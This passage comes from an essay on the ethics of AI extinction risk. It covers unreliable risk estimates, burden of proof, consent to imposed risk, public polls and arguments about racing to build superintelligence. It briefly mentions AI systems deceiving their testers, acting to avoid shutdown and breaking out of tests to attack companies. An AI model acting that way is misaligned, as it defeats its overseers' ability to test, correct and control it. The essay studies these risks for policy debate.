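The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think none of these figures should guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways to estimate a probability. An insurer looks at many similar cases, such as past car accidents. A physicist can sometimes derive it from a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. When neither method is available, people report how likely something feels.

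Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI belongs in the last group. There are no comparable events from which to estimate a rate, and no theory predicts how an AI system of a given design will behave once it is far more capable than people. A forecaster's record doesn't help either, because events this unlikely hardly ever happen. Someone who says 1 percent when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 will look as accurate as a better forecaster for a very long time. They add that governments owe the public reasons it can examine, and that a number without such reasons cannot justify a burdensome restriction on people who disagree with it.

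People who give high estimates concede much of this. Hinton said in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, though he thought a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Russell testified that he could not say where the widely quoted figures come from. Researchers' estimates also rest on different assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) contrasts two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

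Better science might not settle the matter soon. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) point out that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause extinction, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if the danger is real. They therefore ask what a theoretical model would need in order to check one common argument for extinction, that almost any goal would be fatal to humanity if a powerful enough system pursued it to the extreme. The model must include people or tools the system can act through, a world it can take apart for resources, and safeguards that are part of that world and so open to attack. It must also be simple enough for experts to find the system's best strategy, but models that simple tend to lack the other features. They take no position on whether AI will cause extinction,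 and conclude that current science might be unable to tell whether the risk is real.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the percentages are not measurements. But if science could not detect the danger even when it was there, we can conclude very little from the absence of proof. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is also as much a guess as Hinton's 10 percent, so anyone who discards the high estimates for being guesses has to discard the low ones too.

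Someone who has to make a decision still needs an estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is zero, and a 10 percent chance that the pessimists are right and it is 20 percent. Her overall estimate is then 2 percent, which is already at Aaronson's limit. Russell's limit allows a risk of one in a million over a century. To get her estimate that low, she would have to give the pessimists at most a 1-in-200,000 chance of being right, and hardly anyone can be that confident about a technology that does not exist yet.

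Sceptics can reply that this argument works for any frightening story, since one can always give the story a 10 percent weight. They are right to warn against inventing probabilities for ideas that have no support, but the objection is weaker here because the pessimists include some of the people who know the technology best, and AI systems have already broken out of tests and attacked real companies. These facts do not establish a figure of 10 or 20 percent, but they make it unreasonable to treat the pessimists' view as almost certainly false.

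### Who should have to prove what

Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developers, who should show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system. The usual reasons for such a rule apply, since the developers create the hazard, know most about it and would profit most from success, and nobody could correct a fatal mistake afterwards. Similarly, a company that wants to run a nuclear plant has to show that it is safe, and its neighbours don't have to prove that it is dangerous.

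The developers may have no way to meet this burden. Häggström argues that no finite number of tests can cover every situation that a model will encounter in use. The results also mean little if the model could and would deceive its testers, and the tests are partly meant to find out whether it would. If even an honest company cannot show that a superintelligent system is safe, a rule that requires it to do so amounts to a ban for the time being. Russell would probably accept that. He testified that, given how little anyone understands about making these systems safe, making them more capable "doesn't seem like a sensible move".

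There are also arguments for placing the burden of proof on critics of AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that governments give public reasons applies most strongly to a rule that would stop other people's work. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe, so critics could block almost anything if they only had to show that disaster is conceivable. If the promised medicines are real, a ban would also lead to deaths they could have prevented. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* places a substantial burden on anyone who argues that AI could cause literal extinction, since they must explain how it would reach the last survivors. But the paper also notes that extinction could still happen even if its estimated probability is low.

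Both sides are right, but about different claims. Someone who asserts that AI *will* kill everyone should have to show how, and nobody has yet done so in a way that persuades most experts. A company that proposes to expose everyone to the danger is claiming that the risk is low enough to take, and it should have to support that claim because it is the one proposing to act. It needs evidence that an outsider can check, though not proof that the risk is zero. The evidence should cover what a particular system can do, whether its safeguards hold when experts attack them, and how the company would notice a failure in time to stop it. If no such evidence can be had, nobody knows whether the risk is acceptable, and that is a reason to wait for better methods if waiting is possible.

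Some builders have estimated the risk themselves. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more can't defend himself by saying that his critics have no proof, because his own estimate is at least five times Aaronson's limit, though it may include disasters that some people would survive. The burden is on him to show that the benefits justify a higher limit.

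## May the builders impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it?

At a summit on AI in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He called this a "total dereliction of duty", according to Courthouse News' *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Russell thinks the companies' heads know the danger and would like to stop, but cannot stop alone.

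Russell's comparison to Russian roulette suggests two complaints. The odds are bad, since a revolver with one bullet in six chambers kills about 17 percent of the time, and the companies are pointing the gun at people who never agreed to play, whereas ordinary players point it at themselves. Russell did not mention permission in the remarks reporters quoted, but other critics have. Senator Bernie Sanders said in September 2026 that the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Häggström points out that his taxi driver at least asks the passengers before trying to jump the drawbridge, while Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

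The objection that people have not agreed to the risk would stand even if the odds were better. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient without asking her wrongs her even if the operation saves her life. Bostrom's calculations, if they are right, show that many people alive today have good reasons to accept the gamble, but not that anyone has accepted it.

### Why people cannot have a right against all risk

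The American philosopher Robert Nozick explained in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) why it is too strict to forbid people from exposing others to any risk of death without permission. Every driver, and every pilot who flies over a town, slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies. If they needed permission from everyone they endangered, ordinary life would stop.

But a right that protects people only from harm that is certain to happen would be too weak. It would allow someone to play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, as long as the chamber turned out to be empty. The line between permissible and impermissible risks must fall somewhere between the driver's and the gunman's, and Nozick doubted that anyone could derive its exact position from a theory of natural rights.

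Part of his solution was to allow some risky acts if the people who carry them out pay for any harm they cause. A society has reason to forbid other risky acts outright, because people would live in fear of them even if they expected full compensation.

Extinction fits the first treatment poorly, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. It fits the second better, because many people are already afraid. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

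Compensating people for a risk gives a company the right to endanger them only if they were free to refuse the offer. This applies whether the company pays them in advance, perhaps with a share of its profits, or, as a defender might argue, compensates them through cheap medicine and goods.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. In his 2003 article *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

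Driving can pass this test. Drivers endanger one another, but they all gain from being able to travel, and even people who never drive benefit from ambulances and deliveries. A factory owner who lives upstream of a village and poisons its river fails the test, because the villagers bear the risk while he takes the profit.

Unlike the factory owner, the builders share the risk, because a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill them and their children too. This gives them a reason to be careful, but it does not make the exchange fair, just as a drunk driver does not make it fair to endanger other people by risking his own life too.

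The exchange is uneven in other ways. Only a few companies can impose this risk, and nobody else can impose a comparable one on them. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others. Even if Amodei's forecast for the poorest countries is right, hundreds of millions of people would bear the full risk from the start and wait years for much of the benefit. Drivers must also obey speed limits and carry insurance by law, while AI companies still set most of their own safety limits.

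A defender of the builders can reply that AI should be judged as part of a much larger system of scientific and commercial innovation, which has exposed people to many risks they did not choose and has made nearly all of them healthier and richer. For example, someone who takes antibiotics today benefits from research that nobody asked her great-grandparents to approve.

This is a good reply for most uses of AI, including today's medical systems, but it is less convincing for superintelligence. When earlier inventions killed people, the survivors could change the rules, and over time this made the system work to most people's advantage. An accident that killed everyone would end the system, because no one would be left to change the rules.

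A superintelligence project could pass Hansson's test if the risk were very low, people everywhere could count on a share of the benefits, and those exposed had some control over the rules, but none of these conditions holds today.

### Principles that someone could reasonably reject

Contractualism is another way to judge imposed risks. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Whether a person could reasonably reject a principle depends on how their complaint against it compares with the complaints other individuals would have against the alternatives.

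Contractualists make this comparison one person at a time, without adding up small benefits to many people. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match, getting painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks they must free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to his pain.

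Risk makes this harder, because we have to decide when to measure the complaint. Suppose a vaccination programme would protect a million children from a serious disability but would kill one of them, and nobody can know which. If we judge the programme ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, it makes every child better off, so nobody has a reasonable objection. If we judge it ex post, by what happens to those who lose, the programme is wrong, because the child who dies has the strongest complaint: the others are spared something less bad than death.

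In his 1998 book, Scanlon leaned towards the ex post view. He argued that a burden counts no less when it is unlikely to fall on any given person, and that low probability matters mainly in deciding how much care people must take. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the ex ante view, largely because the ex post view seems to forbid vaccination programmes and other policies that most people find clearly acceptable.

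The ex ante view could permit a lottery that picks a few people for fatal medical experiments that will yield cures for everyone else, because each person's chances of survival might be better with the lottery than without it. Yet it would be monstrous to force the people picked to take part. Frick avoids this result by requiring that each step of a plan be justifiable to each person when the step is taken. The lottery fails this test because, after the draw, nobody can justify the experiments to the people they will kill.

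Frick's requirement matters for AI because companies build these systems in stages and learn about them as they go. Suppose a project starts with a 10 percent risk of extinction, and tests have a four-in-five chance of lowering that estimate to 2 percent and a one-in-five chance of raising it to 42 percent. Even if everyone had good reason to accept the project at 10 percent, the company would need a new justification to continue at 42 percent.

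### When everyone loses together

One common objection to imposed risks is that they harm a few people for the benefit of the rest. In the vaccination case, the dead child's parents can complain that other families gained from a programme that killed their child. The objection has less force against a risk of extinction, which falls on everyone at once, because nobody dies if the launch succeeds and nobody is left to benefit if it fails.

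A contractualist of Frick's kind judges the risk ex ante, by whether it improves each person's prospects before the outcome is known. If it does, and no safer option is available, the contractualist has little ground for objecting on anyone's behalf. If even one group of people can expect to lose, its members may have a reasonable objection, even if the average expected gain for the world's population is high.

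On the ex post view, we compare the worst losses on each side. People who die in a failed launch lose all the years they had left, while people who die of old age because nobody launched lose the extra years that success would have given them. If those extra years are few, the victims of a failed launch have the stronger complaint. But if success would add a thousand years, the comparison favours launching even when success is very unlikely, because the ex post view does not discount losses for being improbable. One can resist this conclusion by holding that being killed is grounds for a stronger complaint than missing a cure, which seems right, but the ex post view does not automatically protect people from gambles with a huge prize.

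### A child and an 80-year-old

People do not all have the same stake in the gamble. The following example is only an illustration. Suppose that a successful launch adds 20 years to everyone's life and a failed one kills everyone immediately. A person with *L* years left gains in expectation if

(1 − *x*) × (*L* + 20) > *L*

where *x* is the risk of extinction. The highest risk at which that person still gains is therefore 20/(*L* + 20). A child with 70 years left gains only if the risk is below about 22 percent, but an 80-year-old with 9 years left gains at any risk below about 69 percent.

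| Risk of extinction | Child's expected years (70 without a launch) | 80-year-old's expected years (9 without a launch) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 26 |
| 25% | 67.5 | 22 |
| 50% | 45 | 14.5 |
| 70% | 27 | 8.7 |

If the risk of extinction is 25 or 50 percent, a launch benefits the 80-year-old but makes the child's prospects worse. The child could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the launch.

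At a 10 percent risk, both the child and the 80-year-old gain compared with never launching, but they still disagree about when to launch. Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 2. The child would survive the wait and have 60 years left at the launch, or 80 if it went well, so he could expect 10 + 0.98 × 80, or about 88 years. An immediate launch would give him 81. The 80-year-old would die before the later launch, so he would get 9 years instead of the 26 he could expect from an immediate one.

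The child therefore loses about 7 expected years if the builders hurry, and the old woman loses about 17 if they wait. Ex ante contractualism compares these expected losses, so it favours an early launch. Ex post contractualism compares what each person could actually lose. It favours waiting, because the child could lose at least 70 years in a failed launch, while the old woman could miss at most 20 extra years by waiting. A third method adds up everyone's expected years. With three such children for every such 80-year-old, it also favours waiting, because the children would lose 22 years in total if the builders hurried and the old woman would lose 17 if they waited.

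Giving extra weight to the worse off does not settle the matter, because it is not obvious which of the two is worse off. The woman has less time left, but she can expect to reach 89, while the child, if he is 10, can expect to die at 80. Bostrom expects medical progress to lengthen the lives of the young, so he suggests that in wealthy countries people of about 80 may have the shortest total lives. He also doesn't think that years already lived weaken a person's claim. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but the only dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the younger one has no stronger claim to it.

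A similar conflict exists between rich and poor countries. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in poor countries. Their populations are younger, which narrows the gap in average years remaining, but Bostrom says some gap remains. The shorter remaining lives in poor countries strengthen his case for an earlier launch only if the benefits reach poor people, which nobody has guaranteed.

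These calculations describe what is in people's interests, but nobody has asked the child, the old woman or the poor what they want. A company that launches early to benefit the old is making that decision for them as well as for the young.

### Consent and the veto

Doctors handle unequal stakes by explaining the risks and letting each patient agree or refuse. Häggström finds it plausible at first that Altman should need the same informed consent from everyone he puts at risk, but sees a difficulty that Hansson described in 2006. If everyone may refuse, any one person can veto a project that affects them, so a single objector could have stopped the railways. But it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent if individuals have no right to opt out.

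The bypass patient in Bostrom's surgery comparison can refuse surgery without stopping other patients from having it, but nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence. People who want to take the gamble must therefore take it for everyone else too. Häggström compares this to geoengineering, in which a country or company would deliberately alter the planet's climate.

Informed consent also requires knowing the risk, and nobody can tell people what it is. A doctor may not know the exact odds of an operation, but she can say how earlier patients fared. Patients can also usually withdraw their consent before the operation. People who agreed to develop superintelligence in stages could likewise withdraw theirs at each stage, but not after losing control of the system.

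Häggström concludes that the right standard for projects on this scale is collective consent through democracy, not individual consent. He wants elections in which AI risk is a leading campaign issue and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025, he wrote that none of this existed. He adds that consent would be needed even if nobody died, because the builders themselves expect AI to transform work and most other parts of life.

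By autumn 2026, his first condition was closer to being met in the United States. AI data centres had become an issue in major races before the midterm elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But voters in a campaign about electricity prices and jobs are not deciding whether to accept a risk of extinction. Few Americans in the poll thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, so it would be hard to read the election result as approval of anyone's plan.

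Democratic consent has limits even where elections work well. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's people, and they cannot consent on behalf of Indians or Nigerians. Children cannot vote, though in the example above they have the most years to lose. A majority also may not do whatever it likes to a minority. If 60 percent of voters accepted a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the other 40 percent would still face that risk against their will.

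This last objection can go too far, because governments impose some risk of death on dissenters all the time, for example when they build motorways or fight wars. Countries with nuclear weapons also endanger people in neutral countries, who have no vote. A democratic decision does not mean that everyone has consented, but it lets dissenters argue, vote again and go to court. It is much better than a decision by a few companies, though a vote for a very large risk of extinction would still be hard to justify to the people who voted against it.

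### Technologies that nobody voted on

Defenders of the builders reply that nobody held a referendum on electricity, cars or the internet. If inventors had needed public approval, people would probably have refused many things they now value. The first users of a technology usually learn what it is good for by trying it, so voters cannot judge it before then.

This is a strong argument against requiring a vote on every new product. It is weaker as a defence of superintelligence, because societies have usually gained control over a dangerous technology after seeing what it does. Parliaments wrote traffic laws after cars had killed people. But for some hazards, such as nuclear power, governments required a licence before anyone could operate a plant. Earlier inventors may also have been wrong not to ask the public. Few people today would defend the Manhattan Project's leaders by saying that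 the world had no right to a say in the risk that the atmosphere might ignite.

Using AI is weak evidence of consent to the risk, though defenders might also cite it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults, found that 46 percent used AI tools at least weekly. But someone who uses a chatbot to write a letter has agreed to very little, and people who never use one are in as much danger as its heaviest users. In the ABC poll that The Pulse of NH describes, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, while 57 percent said it was bad for society. Many people apparently use AI and still wish it were developing differently.

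A more serious reply is that blocking AI also kills people who have not agreed to the block. If superintelligence would have prevented all the deaths that now occur, a one-year delay would lead to about 62 million deaths. A dying patient might ask why she has no veto over the block if everyone has one over the launch.

Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save her. A hospital, for example, may not run a dangerous experiment on a whole town to save its own patients, even if those patients would otherwise die. This difference gives the people endangered by an AI launch a stronger claim than those who would miss its benefits under a ban. A ban is also easier to correct than a launch because a legislature can repeal it, though repeal would come too late for people who had died in the meantime.

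It is sometimes acceptable to impose a risk on people who have not agreed to it. An ambulance may break the speed limit, even though this endangers pedestrians without their consent, because the danger is small, the law grants the exemption, and the driver must still take care. The deaths that would occur during a delay in building advanced AI are a good reason for the public to consider accepting some risk, but they do not give a private company the authority to set that risk for everyone.

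### The 2025 statement and its poll

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The announcement presented a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories therefore required public support even for a superintelligence that scientists judged safe.

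The signatories include Hinton, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and other reports. This range shows that the demand has support across political lines. The Future of Life Institute has counted 71,390 signatures, but that total is much weaker evidence of public support, because people who disagreed had nothing to sign and it amounts to about one person in 112,000 worldwide.

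The institute had published better evidence three days before the statement, in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute commissioned the Bryson Gillette survey mentioned above, which polled 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

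Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports a survey that described "superhuman AI" to respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 percent wanted development only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent thought companies should develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

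The description may have affected the answers. Respondents read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, which is fairly balanced. But they also read that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which might alarm people who had never considered it. A campaign group paid for the survey, which is another possible source of bias. Still, supporters and opponents would be level only if biased wording accounted for the whole gap of 48 percentage points between them.

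Sixty-seven percent of respondents called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to. Most people apparently share the builders' hopes and fears, but many of them draw the opposite conclusion about what to do.

Better-informed respondents seemed more cautious. Among people with high scores on a quiz about what AI can already do, 79 percent called extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly measured whether they already believed in the dangers. People who work in AI were far more open to unrestricted development, with 52 percent supporting it. These results are weak evidence of what a fully informed public would choose.

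### Other polls from 2025 and 2026

Four American polls from September and October 2026 covered related questions. The Los Angeles Times reported one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, and The Pulse of NH reported one by ABC News. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the other two in separate articles. Politico conducted one, and Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill in Congress in the other.

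| Poll | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |
| Politico | Whether to pause work on more advanced models | 48% pause, 31% continue | Common Dreams |
| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules, and to ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |

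Support for a pause differs by 20 percentage points between the last two rows because Data for Progress asked about a temporary pause combined with new safety rules, which is easier to accept than a pause alone. Wording also explains why Politico reported that 63 percent of Americans think AI could destroy humanity, while ABC found that only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Politico's figure includes people who see a "moderate" risk.

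CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States may be unable to slow down and stay ahead unless China slows down too. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and described opinion as mixed, with people seeing both risks and benefits.

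Poll results are most consistent on who should be in charge of AI. Around eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, which surveyed 1,202 adults in summer 2025, found that people were wary of government regulation but more wary of unregulated AI.

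Earlier research also found that the public prefers outside control. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 400 American voters and 120 AI experts. More than half of each group wanted international bodies or treaties to manage the risks. Only about 26 percent of voters and 15 percent of experts would have left this to technology companies. The voters wanted slower development than the experts did.

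In the Bryson Gillette survey, opponents of superhuman AI were older than average and supporters were younger. Bostrom's model might lead one to expect the opposite, since older people would be the most eager to hurry if everyone followed their narrow interest in living longer. People under 30 were the most negative about AI in the autumn 2026 polls, but those questions concerned AI in general. Bostrom warns that stated preferences may differ from interests, because people disagree about the facts and do not care only about themselves. This is another reason to ask people what they want before acting on a calculation of what is good for them.

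### What a poll can authorise

Polls can refute a claim that the public has quietly agreed to the risk. A builder who says that people want superintelligence as fast as possible has to explain why only 5 percent of respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey chose that option. Legislators can also learn from polls which conditions people attach to their support. In these surveys, the main condition is proof of safety before development.

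A favourable poll would not give the builders permission. Respondents answer in a few minutes, often about systems they have just heard of, and they know that nothing will happen as a result. They cannot negotiate the terms or hold anyone to them. If 60 percent of Americans told a pollster that they liked the idea of superintelligence, that would not give any company the right to risk the lives of the other 40 percent, or of people in countries that were not polled.

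For the same reasons, an unfavourable poll does not by itself forbid the builders to proceed. Majorities can be wrong about technology, and legislators have a duty to weigh the deaths that a delay might cause as well as their voters' fears. But a legislature can hold hearings, question the companies under oath, and pass a law that a later legislature can repeal.

The phrase "strong public buy-in" does not specify how large a majority is needed, in which countries, or who would measure it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China, whose governments would at first control the agreement's executive council. That might make people safer, but most of the world would still have no vote on when the halt should end. For broader consent, many governments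 would have to decide before each major step towards superintelligence, while people could still refuse.

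## Does it excuse a builder that someone else would build it anyway?

Critics accuse the builders of endangering people without their consent. Builders often reply that the danger would exist without them, because if one company stopped, another would build the same technology, perhaps with less care. Altman gave this reason in a May 2015 email to Musk, written before OpenAI existed and made public through their lawsuit. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

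OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit alternative to Google's DeepMind. Five years later, Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic to put more weight on safety. Both companies were founded to build AI more safely than existing developers, but they also added to the competition.

### The case for a careful builder

Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version of the defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the probability of disaster depends on how builders train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He therefore objects to picturing AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds. He founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without that company.

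Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them, and a reputation for responsible conduct attracts talented people, which puts pressure on competitors to match it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He denies that the plan is to rush out safe AI before others finish unsafe AI. But he admits that a company sets an example most effectively when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

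His other argument is that an authoritarian state might get powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In an earlier interview, ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, he compared powerful AI to adding ten million geniuses to a country's population. They would speed up its economy and science, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. A dictatorship that got such a system well before anyone else might be impossible to remove.

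Anthropic is therefore claiming that its participation makes everyone safer, which is a stronger claim than saying its refusal would change nothing. It can be true only if someone else would build the technology soon anyway, some builders are more careful than others, and the careful one has a real chance of winning or of changing how its rivals behave.

### When joining lowers the risk

Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careful company stays out of the race. If it joins, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, and the risk is then only 10 percent. If it loses, the risk is 22 percent, because an extra competitor has made everyone hurry. The total risk is

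0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 22% = 18.4%

Joining therefore helps. But if the faster race raises the risk after losing to 25 percent instead of 22, the total risk is 20.5 percent and joining does harm. Joining neither helps nor harms when the risk after losing is about 24.3 percent.

| Chance that the careful company wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if it loses | Total risk (20% if it stays out) |
|---|---|---|---|
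| 30% | 10% | 22% | 18.4% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 20.5% |
| 15% | 10% | 22% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 18% | 15.6% |

Nobody has measured these quantities, so a founder has to guess how dangerous the race would be without the company, how likely the company is to win, how much safer its AI would be, and how much its entry would speed up the others. The third and fourth rows show that a founder who overrates the company's chances or its carefulness can easily mistake a harmful decision for a helpful one. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since the founders who join are the ones whose guesses made joining look helpful.

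The last row describes a successful race to the top, in which the company's example makes its rivals safer even when they win. OpenAI's promise in September 2026 to match one of Anthropic's safety commitments is some evidence for this. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race to superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading them is worth the extra speed. Amodei's story about recruits is weak evidence against Mowshowitz, because it comes from the head of the company and is about rivals' interest in a practice, which they may not adopt.

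The comparison with staying out also omits other things the founders could do, such as campaigning for limits, working on safety at a university or advising a government. If such work cut the risk from 20 percent to 17, joining the race would be the worse choice even in the first row.

### What a race does to careful teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

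A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each team then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, it raises that chance by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. It also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

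*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*). The report by Armstrong and colleagues also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, so that differences in skill matter as much as differences in caution, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
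|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. Letting teams learn how they stand also raises the risk, because they can then see when cutting safety would benefit them. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity. A team with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 therefore has a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent risk of disaster. If enmity fell to 0.5, the safety level would rise to 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60 percent.

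But when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own, as the last two rows show. An extra team can also reduce the risk if skill matters far more than haste and teams know only their own capability. With *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others.

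In the model, good intentions may not be enough, because a careful company faces the same temptation to cut precautions as the others. The more strongly it believes that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, the more danger it has reason to accept in order to win. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is an argument for high enmity towards some rivals, so builders who accept his warning may cut their own precautions.

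But every team in the model has the same values, so the model cannot test Anthropic's claim that its leaders care more about safety than their rivals do. The model also assumes that only the first AI matters, and its percentages depend on values of *μ* and *e* that nobody knows. It is good evidence that adding a careful company can make a race more dangerous, but weak evidence about how often this happens.

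### Racing against China

Defenders of building often say that if American companies stopped, China would win. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that superintelligence could give a dictatorship lasting power, but argue that racing is still the wrong response.

They describe three dangers of a race. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A race could also start a war, because each side might fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and because governments might give AI a role in decisions about nuclear weapons. Many advanced computer chips come from Taiwan, whose disputed status could already lead to a conflict between the United States and China. Finally, people could lose control of AI altogether because the race leaves too little time for alignment.

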